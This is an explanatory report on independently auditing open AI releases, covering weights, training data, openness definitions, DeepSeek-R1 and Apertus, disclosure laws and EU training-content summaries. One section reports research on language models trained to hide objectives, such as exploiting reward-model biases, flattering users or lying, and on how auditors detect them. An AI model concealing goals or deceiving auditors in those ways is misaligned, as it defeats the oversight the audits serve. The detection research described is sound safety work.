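# Auditing Open AI Models and Datasets: What Independent Checks of Data, Weights and Systemic Risk Require

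## What open AI releases contain and what an audit is

An open AI release is a set of files that a developer publishes so that other people can run, study or change an AI model. It contains at least the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model using the weights and the architecture, the design that determines how those numbers combine. Some developers also publish the training data and the code. An audit of a release uses evidence to check whether claims about the model are true or whether it meets the criteria it should. What an outside auditor can test depends on which files the developer published, which the word "open" does not reliably indicate.

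Such releases now account for a large share of AI use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that weights were downloadable for eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

### The parts of a release

A complete release has nine parts.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can check with it |
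|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | How the model behaves on any test, and how it behaves after someone alters it |
| Architecture | The network's design, usually with code to run it | Whether the weights load and run, and whether the model has the stated size |
| Training data | The text, images or sound used in training | Whether a given document, phone number or test question is in it |
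| Data-processing code | Programs that filter and mix the raw data | Whether the filters work as described, and what they throw away |
| Training code | Programs and settings for the training run | Whether the stated method could have produced these weights |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | When a behaviour appeared, and whether one copy leads to the next |
| Test code | Questions, prompts and scoring programs | Whether the reported scores come out again |
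| Documents | Technical report, data descriptions and model card (purpose, training, test results, limits) | What the developer claims, and so what there is to test |
| Licence | The terms of use | Whether an auditor may run and alter the model and share the result |

An auditor can use a model's weights to establish that it does something, but usually also needs the data and checkpoints to find out why. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James gives the example of Olmo, a language model that the research institute Ai2 released with its full training data. Researchers added new information to that data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. Steen-James writes that only an open-source release makes such a study possible. That is slightly too strong, since anyone can train an open-weight model further on new facts.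 But with only the final weights, they cannot resume the original training from an intermediate checkpoint with the original data.

### Degrees of openness

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. "Open source" is a more demanding term. The Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its definition for AI in October 2024. A system qualifies if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission, and if the developer supplies what people need in order to do so:

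- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It covers where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and it lists where to get whatever is public or for sale;
- the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, which might include checkpoints from key stages of training.

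The definition allows for data that the developer cannot share. A model trained on patient records could qualify if its developer described the records thoroughly. In its explanatory text *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative asks for all "legally shareable" data, which leaves the same gap. A good description may be enough for someone building a similar model, but an auditor looking for a leaked phone number has to search the data itself. The developer of a fully open model closes most of that gap by releasing the weights, the training code, the documentation, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it.

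Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but the Initiative points out in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. The licence gives permission to study files that the developer may never have published.

Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside this finding come from the older definition for software, which has no item on training data, so it is hard to tell how complete a recipe had to be to pass. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, opens the same report with a Swiss consortium that released its weights, data and training code, so the finding does not mean that nobody publishes a recipe.

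Some releases fall in between. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, includes a table of reasoning models that lists Phi-4 Reasoning and Magistral with open weights but no open data, INTELLECT-2 with both, and Nemotron 3 Nano with weights, code and "most training data". An auditor who finds a document in the public portion of Nemotron's data can prove that the developer had it in the data, but one who doesn't find it there can't tell whether the rest contains it.

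### Apertus and DeepSeek-R1 compared

Krikorian's Swiss example matches Apertus, a family of language models that the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released in September 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and called it "fully open-source" in the release note. The comparison below draws on the developers' own reports, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It also draws on the European Open Source AI Index, one of several projects that grade releases for transparency.

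| Part | Apertus, first version | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, at 8 and 70 billion parameters | Public, with six smaller models trained on R1's outputs |
| Architecture and code to run it | Public | Public |
| Data for the base model | Public datasets, with scripts that rebuild the training mix | None; a short description |
| Data for later training | Public | Samples, with statistics |
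| Data-processing code | Public | None |
| Training code | Public | None |
| Checkpoints | Intermediate and final | Base model and final models; none of the three intermediate versions in the paper |
| Test code | Public test suite | Prompts and scoring rules in the paper |
| Documents | Technical report, model card, data sheets | Technical report, journal article, brief model card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT, with a separate licence for the base model |

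Outsiders cannot fully check statements about R1's training data without the full files. Guo and colleagues write that R1's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), all from ordinary web pages and e-books. They add that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly gained some of those models' knowledge. Nobody outside DeepSeek can count those pages. The amount of later training data is also unclear. A table in the paper lists 146,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model practises on tasks and receives rewards. The text mentions a further 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 questions on harmlessness, which would bring the total to 166,000 if the table leaves them out. A reader with the full files could easily check whether it does. The January 2026 revision of the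 paper says the data is publicly released but gives the address only as "xxx". The version in the journal Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, has a working link to data samples.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also say they removed the pages of every site whose owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages that older crawls had collected before the owner objected. Anyone can compare the training data with the lists of blocked sites, because the team published both.

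Second-hand accounts of a release are less reliable than the files themselves. A slide by the Apertus team, in CSCS (2026), marks DeepSeek's training code as partly available, perhaps because DeepSeek shares a column with Alibaba's Qwen models. According to the index, R1's repository contains no code at all. The engineers behind Open-R1, an attempt to rebuild the model openly, also listed the training code and datasets as missing, according to BGR's *Open-R1 Is A Truly Open Version Of DeepSeek AI*. The index also has errors. Its December 2025 page for R1 reports no peer-reviewed paper, although Nature had published one three months earlier.

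Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can check claims about the models' behaviour by rerunning the tests and trying to strip out the safeguards. The European Open Source AI Index's conclusion that the models are "too closed to enable serious auditing" is therefore right only for claims about data and training.

A new version of a model can also be less open than the last. When the Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, the code that prepared its new text data was still "soon to come", according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Outsiders could then inspect the first version's text filters but not the new ones.

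Public files may still be impractical to use. Guo and colleagues' instructions for running R1 assume sixteen H800 graphics processors. At one byte for each of its 671 billion parameters, the model's weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes that eight H800s hold. More generally, Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, distinguish a release's properties (which files, which licence) from the actions it allows and the effects people hope for, such as autonomy or accountability. They argue that the properties guarantee neither the actions nor the effects.

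### From data sources to affected people

Following a model past its release helps show where those effects arise. Apertus is a convenient example because so much of its path is public.

1. Data sources: much of the text comes from FineWeb-2, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
2. Developer: the Swiss team filters the data and trains the model.
3. Hub: the team posts the weights on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets for download.
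4. Makers of derivatives (models made by changing another model): researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models.
5. Hosting companies: the telecommunications firm Swisscom and the Public AI network offered the first version as a service, as reported in IDM's *Swiss Open Source AI Targets Compliance*.
6. Deployers: the Canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with Apertus, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, searches years of parliamentary transcripts with it, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).
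7. Affected people: residents who rely on a translated document, or politicians whose past statements Bajour compares with what they did later.

Not every model passes through every link. Bajour, for example, runs Apertus on its own machines and needs no hosting company. But less information is public further along the chain. Anyone can inspect the developer's data and code, but only the canton knows which version it runs, with what instructions, and, if anyone has measured it, with what error rate on legal Italian. An audit of the weights on Hugging Face does not cover the canton's use of the model.

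Paris and Rismani describe a similar failure on the users' side. In their fictional case, an organisation releases every part of a model for a minority dialect so that its speakers can adapt it, but the speakers never learn that they can. The case shows how such a failure could happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

### Disclosure, evaluation and audit

Disclosure means that a developer publishes information about its own model. Evaluation means running a test and measuring the result. In an audit, the auditor starts from a stated claim or criterion, gathers evidence for and against it, and reports a conclusion. For example, the Apertus team made a disclosure when it published its claim about blocked sites. Counting how many documents in the data come from each site would be an evaluation. An auditor would decide in advance how many documents from blocked sites count as a failure,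 run the comparison, and report whether the claim holds.

Auditors also differ in their ties to the developer. A first-party auditor is on the developer's staff. A second-party auditor, in most writing on AI, is a contractor hired by the developer; in quality management the term more often means a customer inspecting a supplier. A third-party auditor has no such tie and may be a university group, a newspaper or a regulator. An audit is independent when the developer does not control the party that carries it out. Staff and contractors usually see more than third parties, but the developer can decide what they look at and what they publish. Open weights narrow the gap in access, since a third party can start work without asking the developer.

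By these definitions, the CSCS slide, on which only Apertus gets full marks, is a first-party assessment. The European Open Source AI Index is a third-party assessment, but it is limited because it grades which files exist and how well the developer documents them, and does not test whether the files' contents are true.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

Many audits of large models concern systemic risk, a term defined in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act. It means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain from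 developer to user.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus model, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. R1's base model uses 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, not counting the later training that produced R1. Both estimates are below the threshold, but the European Commission can still designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

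The second meaning, familiar from banking, is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. Suppose five employers screen applicants with five unrelated models, and each model wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the errors are independent, all five reject one good applicant in 100,000. If all five products are derivatives of one open-weight model and inherit the same errors, they all reject one in ten. Each product is as accurate as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem, and an auditor has to know which models share an ancestor.

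### The steps of an audit

An audit of an open release runs in this order:

1. Choose a question, and work out what evidence would answer it.
2. Check the documents for what they claim and what they leave out.
3. Inspect the training data, or whatever part of it is public.
4. Confirm which model the files contain and which earlier models it came from.
5. Test whether the weights fit the training that the developer describes.
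6. Rerun the reported tests and compare the scores.
7. Assess systemic risk, including what the model can do after someone alters it.
8. Measure what happens once people use the model and its derivatives.

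## Choosing the audit question and the evidence it needs

People who ask for an audit usually start with a question such as "is this model safe?" or "is the data lawful?" These questions are too vague to audit, because two auditors could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it was good enough. The auditor has to replace the question with a claim that evidence could show to be false, and then find out who holds that evidence.

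### From a vague aim to a testable claim

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) states that a robustness claim needs an object, a condition and an acceptance criterion. In its example, an image classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy on images with a stated amount of random noise. Passing this test does not show that the classifier can cope with fog or blur. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the auditor should name the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and should fix the rule for reaching a verdict before reading any of the records.

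The question "Is this model safe?" can cover many claims, such as "Without operator instructions, this version of the weights complies with at most 5% of harmful requests drawn at random from a named Italian-language collection." The auditor also has to decide who or what judges whether a reply complies. A model could pass this test and still comply with the same requests when they are written in German.

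The 5% is the tolerance. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 requests and the model complies with 36. The rate is 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 4.8%, so the evidence supports the claim. If the model complies with 70, the interval is 5.4% to 8.6%, which contradicts the claim. If it complies with 45, the interval is 3.2% to 5.8%, which includes 5%, so the auditor can't decide without sending more requests. An auditor who set the tolerance after seeing that last result could choose 6% to support the claim or 3% to contradict it, depending on which verdict the client wanted.

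The question "Is the data lawful?" also has to be broken into narrower claims, such as that no page in the training data comes from a site on a given opt-out list. A single such page contradicts that claim. Supporting it is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records are complete. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company whose AI agent sends emails and keeps a signed log of them. The signature can be valid even if the agent left an email out of the log. In their example, the log shows three emails, but the company's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four.

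A published training dataset has the same weakness, because the developer decides what goes into it. Finding a blocked page there disproves the claim, but finding none confirms it only for the published files. To confirm it for the model, the auditor also needs independent evidence that the developer trained the weights on those files and nothing else.

### How much of the data a question requires

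Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort what a developer can provide into five levels:

- 1a, dataset description: the size and sources of the data, how the developer processed it, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material;
- 1b, supply-chain description: who collected, licensed and labelled the data, and on what terms;
- 2a, membership queries: a yes or no answer on whether a given document is in the data;
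- 2b, partial access: a sample, or some of the datasets;
- 2c, full access.

They then match each transparency goal to the minimum disclosure needed to meet it. The table lists the goals that matter most for privacy, copyright and test contamination (test questions appearing in the training data).

| Goal | Least level | What is still hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data includes personal information | 1a and 1b | Whether the description is true; a regulator may need the data, or complaints from people whose details the model reveals |
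| Find out whether one's own name is in the data | 2a | A "no" answer |
| Find out whether one's own book is in the data | 2a | A "no" answer |
| Learn whether the developer licensed the data | 1b | Whether the licences cover everything; regulators may depend on complaints from owners |
| Learn whether the developer removed test questions | 1a | Whether the filter worked; the model's behaviour may expose large failures |
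| Find out whether particular test questions are in the data | 2a | The answers, although unusual test scores may give a hint |
| Judge whether the data represents a population | 2b, with a large random sample, or 2c | Whether the sample is random |

These levels are enough only if the developer answers truthfully. An independent auditor can't assume that, and will often need the full data to check the developer's answer about whether a text was in it. Anyone can search the training data of a fully open model, but an auditor who has only the weights must infer what was in the data from the model's output. This inference can be wrong because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and can produce word for word a passage that was never in its training data.

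The auditor also has to define what counts as a match. A search for identical runs of words misses paraphrases and translations, so a developer could truthfully report no matches for a novel after training on a reworded copy. Even confirming that the novel is in the dataset may not settle whether the data is lawful, because it is still disputed whether training on it counts as fair use in the United States.

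Data is the wrong evidence for some audit questions, such as whether a model treats two groups differently. A representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment, because developers can correct for skewed data during training or introduce a bias of their own. Auditors can answer this question more directly by testing the model's outputs.

### Why disclosure often misses its purpose

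One of the three gaps that Shen and colleagues identify in transparency laws is the specification gap, between what a law is for and what it makes developers disclose. Their main case is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data. Supporters wanted the law to help consumers choose products and to ease privacy and copyright problems. After objections, legislators reduced the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary". A novelist who wants to know whether their book is in the training data needs a membership query, which no current policy requires. In its statement under the law, Google says its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". An auditor could never show this to be false, because of the word "may".

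The enforcement gap is that no one makes developers comply or checks that their disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American nutrition labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped checking labels this way. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and California would probably enforce it under a state law that caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books also invites a lawsuit, which may cost it more than the penalty for not disclosing.

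The impact gap is that even accurate disclosures may change nothing. Consumers may not understand them, or every competing model may rely on the same kind of data. Companies can also change the label without changing the product. When American food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, since they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting.

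Publishing the full data closes the specification gap for questions about what the data contains, and it lets volunteers do some of the checking, but the impact gap remains. For example, a novelist who finds their book in a public dataset still needs a court, a regulator or a willing developer to act.

### Trading access for queries and compute

Auditors who study a model's behaviour mostly argue with companies about access to the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much that access helps compared with more queries or more computing. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied what it could see, how many queries it learned from and how large it was.

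| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the response to a different input as the answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers |
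| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 for each language model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

Hidden layers hold the model's intermediate calculations, which an auditor can read only with the weights or the developer's help. Using them in the fairness task reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The small effect of hidden layers makes sense because the fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which anyone who can query the model can see.

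For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how well they separated bad answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only a classifier's predictions stayed at about 0.5 on manipulated answers, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05.

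In the lie-detection results, probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. An auditor without access to internals can therefore recover much of the loss by collecting thirty times as many transcripts, but on average not all of it. The exception was Mistral's model, for which extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

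These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on lies of that kind and 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something dangerous. Adding training transcripts often slightly lowered the score on those other kinds. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found no lies should therefore say which kind of lie it was trained on.

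The exchange rates are rough. In two of the three tasks, the target models were tiny, each with fewer than a thousand parameters, calculated from the layer sizes that Goyal and colleagues give. The study's contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test set, which overstates how well every combination of resources performs. "Compute" here means the size of the probe and excludes the computation needed to run the audited model.

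### What open weights leave the auditor short of

Anyone who downloads a model has the access that companies are reluctant to give. An auditor can keep a fixed copy and run it without the filters and hidden instructions of a commercial product. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that open weights are enough to evaluate and compare models. For questions about why a model behaves as it does, they point to models released with data, code and checkpoints, such as Pythia, Olmo and SmolLM.

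Goyal and colleagues' manipulation task also largely disappears, because the developer can't swap the answers when the auditor runs the model. The auditor can query the model without permission but needs hardware to run it. Labelled examples can be even scarcer than hardware. Training the lie detector required thousands of replies that someone had already sorted into lies and honest answers.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. It proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, with model access and information increasing together. An open-weight release such as DeepSeek-R1 can provide the top level of model access but little information about the base model's training data.

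A model download also lacks usage records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies logs, operators' instructions and records of tool use as a different kind of evidence from weights and training data. The business that deploys a model typically holds these records, so an auditor with all of the developer's files may still not know what users asked.

### The 2025 auditing game

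Some claims are hard to test even with the weights, because a model might behave well during tests and differently elsewhere. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. They conclude that auditors need evidence from inside the model.

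In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such an objective. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and also trained it not to reveal this. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data distinguished the three successful teams from the fourth, which could only query the model.

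In the auditing game, the training data may have mattered more than the weights. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data". If so, an auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data lacks the more useful of the two. But the game involved only one model, and the one team without access lacked both weights and data, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

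*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. Each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B was given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. After each investigation, the agent could make ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best tool, and on the models trained hardest not to confess, they did worse on average than chat alone.

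Seth and Sankarapu may be right in principle that evidence from inside a model is necessary, but the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried rarely supplied it. Open weights still helped, because the best tool fed the model raw text outside the chat format, which anyone running the weights can do and a visitor to a chat website usually can't.

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as the method's detection rate. Suppose an auditor puts the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour at 10%, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the detection rate is 58%, one run that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 4.5%. If it is 22.2%, the average across tools on the hardest group of models in the test, the chance falls only to about 8%. It is therefore better to audit the claim that a named method, with a known detection rate on models like this one, found no hidden objective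 than the claim that the model has none.

### Four claims about one open model

Apertus, the Swiss model whose training data and code are public, shows that different parties can hold the evidence for different claims about the same model. The claims below concern the first version of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the tolerances are illustrative.

| Vague aim | Testable claim | Evidence, and who supplies it | Public? |
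|---|---|---|---|
| Is the data lawful? | No page in the training data comes from a site that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025 | The training data and the lists of blocked sites, from the developer | Yes |
| Are the test scores real? | Less than 1% of the questions in a named public test share a run of 13 words with the training data | The training data, from the developer; the questions, from the test's makers | Yes |
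| Is the model safe? | With no operator's instructions, it complies with at most 5% of harmful requests from a named Italian collection | The weights, from the developer; the requests and scoring rule, from the auditor | The weights are |
| Is it good enough for government work? | At most 2% of the documents that the Canton of Ticino translated with it in 2026 contain an error that changes the meaning | Originals, unedited translations and the model version used, from the canton; judgements from professional translators | No |

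An auditor can test the first two claims on the same data, but the checks require different amounts of work. To check for blocked sites, the auditor can compare web addresses, if the dataset keeps them. To look for test questions, the auditor must search the full text, which is about 60 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens at roughly four bytes each. The auditor can disprove either claim using the public files, but those files can't fully support it until someone confirms that they match what the developer trained on.

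The canton's error rate depends on its instructions, documents and human checks as well as the model, so an auditor can't measure it by translating published laws with the downloaded weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls judging a whole system by one part of it an "abstraction error". Testing the fourth claim therefore requires the canton's cooperation, unless the law gives the auditor a right to its records.

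The canton would need to hand over only a random sample of 150 documents. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in that sample would be about 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A sample without errors would therefore support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level, provided the auditor, not the canton, draws it.

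## Checking the documentation

The developer's own documents are the easiest evidence to collect, and they contain most of the claims worth auditing. By checking them, an auditor can find out whether any are missing, incomplete or inconsistent with the released files. A complete and consistent document may still be false.

### Datasheets and model cards

Two voluntary formats shaped most of today's documents. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of every dataset answer a fixed list of questions: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their card lists the model's makers and version, its intended uses, the training and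 test data, and test results broken down by group, such as age or skin type. They designed it mainly for models that do a single task, such as detecting smiles. Developers of general-purpose language models can't list every use in advance, so the section on intended uses is often vague in modern cards.

Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on the hub Hugging Face in a 2024 study and found that only 44.2% of models had one, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often.

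Today the model card of an open-weight model is usually the page the hub displays beside the weights. Its description of the training data may be very short. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticised OpenAI and Google for describing the data only briefly in the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Datasheets are now most common for research datasets and fully open models such as Apertus. Both formats still make good checklists, because an auditor can mark which of the original questions the developer skipped.

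### The EU training-content summary

Since 2 August 2025, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model has an open-source licence. For models already on the market by then, the deadline is 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The summary must use the form set out in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning.

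| Part of the template | What the developer must disclose | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model version, any base model, types of data, size of each type in one of three bands, latest collection date, languages | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest | Names of the smaller ones |
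| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of data | Who licensed it, and on what terms |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Data the developer crawled | Crawlers and their behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Yes or no, and which services it came from | How much |
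| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | How much |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data that paid workers labelled | How much |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | How the filters work in detail |

How much a reader can learn depends on the thresholds between size bands. For text, the three bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, is in the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

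Contrary to what Maynard writes, the template does require developers to name some datasets, namely large public ones. A public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer uses, so at most 33 datasets of each type can qualify. Suppose a developer uses 10 trillion tokens of public text, including a collection of a million books at 100,000 tokens each. The collection comes to 100 billion tokens, or 1% of the text, so the developer does not have to name it.

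The domain list covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. A large company that crawls two million domains must list 200,000 of them. A small company that crawls as many must list only 1,000, because its requirement is the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that it is unclear whether developers should rank domains separately for each type of content, such as text or images, or all together. If a copyright holder asks about a domain that isn't listed, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that the developer answer.

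A developer that takes its web pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, names the archive as a public dataset and lists no domains. A novelist could then search the archive for their own site, but only if the developer also names the dated snapshots it used. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers don't name them. It comes from AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College Dublin group where two of the Blankvoort study's three authors work.

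When a company modifies someone else's model and becomes the provider of the result, its summary needs to cover only the data it added. The reader must follow a link to the original model's summary for the rest, and there may not be one. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Hugging Face built SmolLM3 on an earlier model but gave no details about that model in the summary.

The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether the data included a particular book or picture.

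### Openness classes and machine-readable records

Matt White and colleagues published the Model Openness Framework in 2024 with the Linux Foundation. It sorts releases into three classes by which parts the developer has published under a suitable open licence:

- Class III, Open Model: the architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, model card and data card.
- Class II, Open Tooling: everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
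- Class I, Open Science: everything in Class II, plus the training data, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper.

DeepSeek-R1 can't reach Class II because DeepSeek published no training code. Apertus's Swiss developers have released the data, processing code and checkpoints that distinguish Class I. Developers usually classify their own models, so an auditor should treat the class as a claim and open the files to check that they are there.

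Other standards put documentation in a form that programs can read. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, records a dataset's licence, the location and structure of its files, and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, which lists a piece of software's components with their versions, licences and checksums. Both formats now cover AI. In SPDX 3.0, for instance, a developer can record which datasets a model was trained and tested on.

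With such a record, an auditor can compare thousands of downloaded files with their checksums automatically. But the files will still match if the developer left a dataset out of the record.

### How to check a document

An auditor first has to find the summary, which can take longer than reading it. The Commission wants it on the developer's website and wherever the developer distributes the model, so an open-weight model's summary should be on the hub beside the weights. There is no central register. Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web for the document's official title, then went through model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. AI Accountability Lab found OpenAI's summary on a general help page about the AI Act, and came across those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. Hugging Face had built SmolLM3's summary into an interactive web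 page, so Maynard had to extract the text from the page's source code. An auditor who finds nothing should report where and when they looked, and write "not found" instead of "does not exist".

Next, the auditor saves a dated copy with its checksum and notes exactly which model files the document describes. Developers revise documents, and sometimes remove information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual rating of AI companies (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its flagship model took 6 × 10²³ operations, but no longer disclosed training compute a year later. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the EU summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The document may also be vague about which model it covers. AI Accountability Lab criticises Google for publishing single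 summaries that cover whole families of differently trained models.

To test completeness, the auditor marks each field in the template as answered, explicitly not applicable, or blank. A blank field doesn't mean "no". An answer also has to address the question. In a document about its open-weight model Phi-4, Microsoft answers a question about the use of public data by saying it "follows all relevant laws and regulations" on personal information. AI Accountability Lab found similar problems elsewhere, such as Anthropic's wording that "some data was collected up to" a given date and Microsoft's that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Like Google's "may" in its California statement, such wording can't be disproved, so the auditor should count the field as unanswered.

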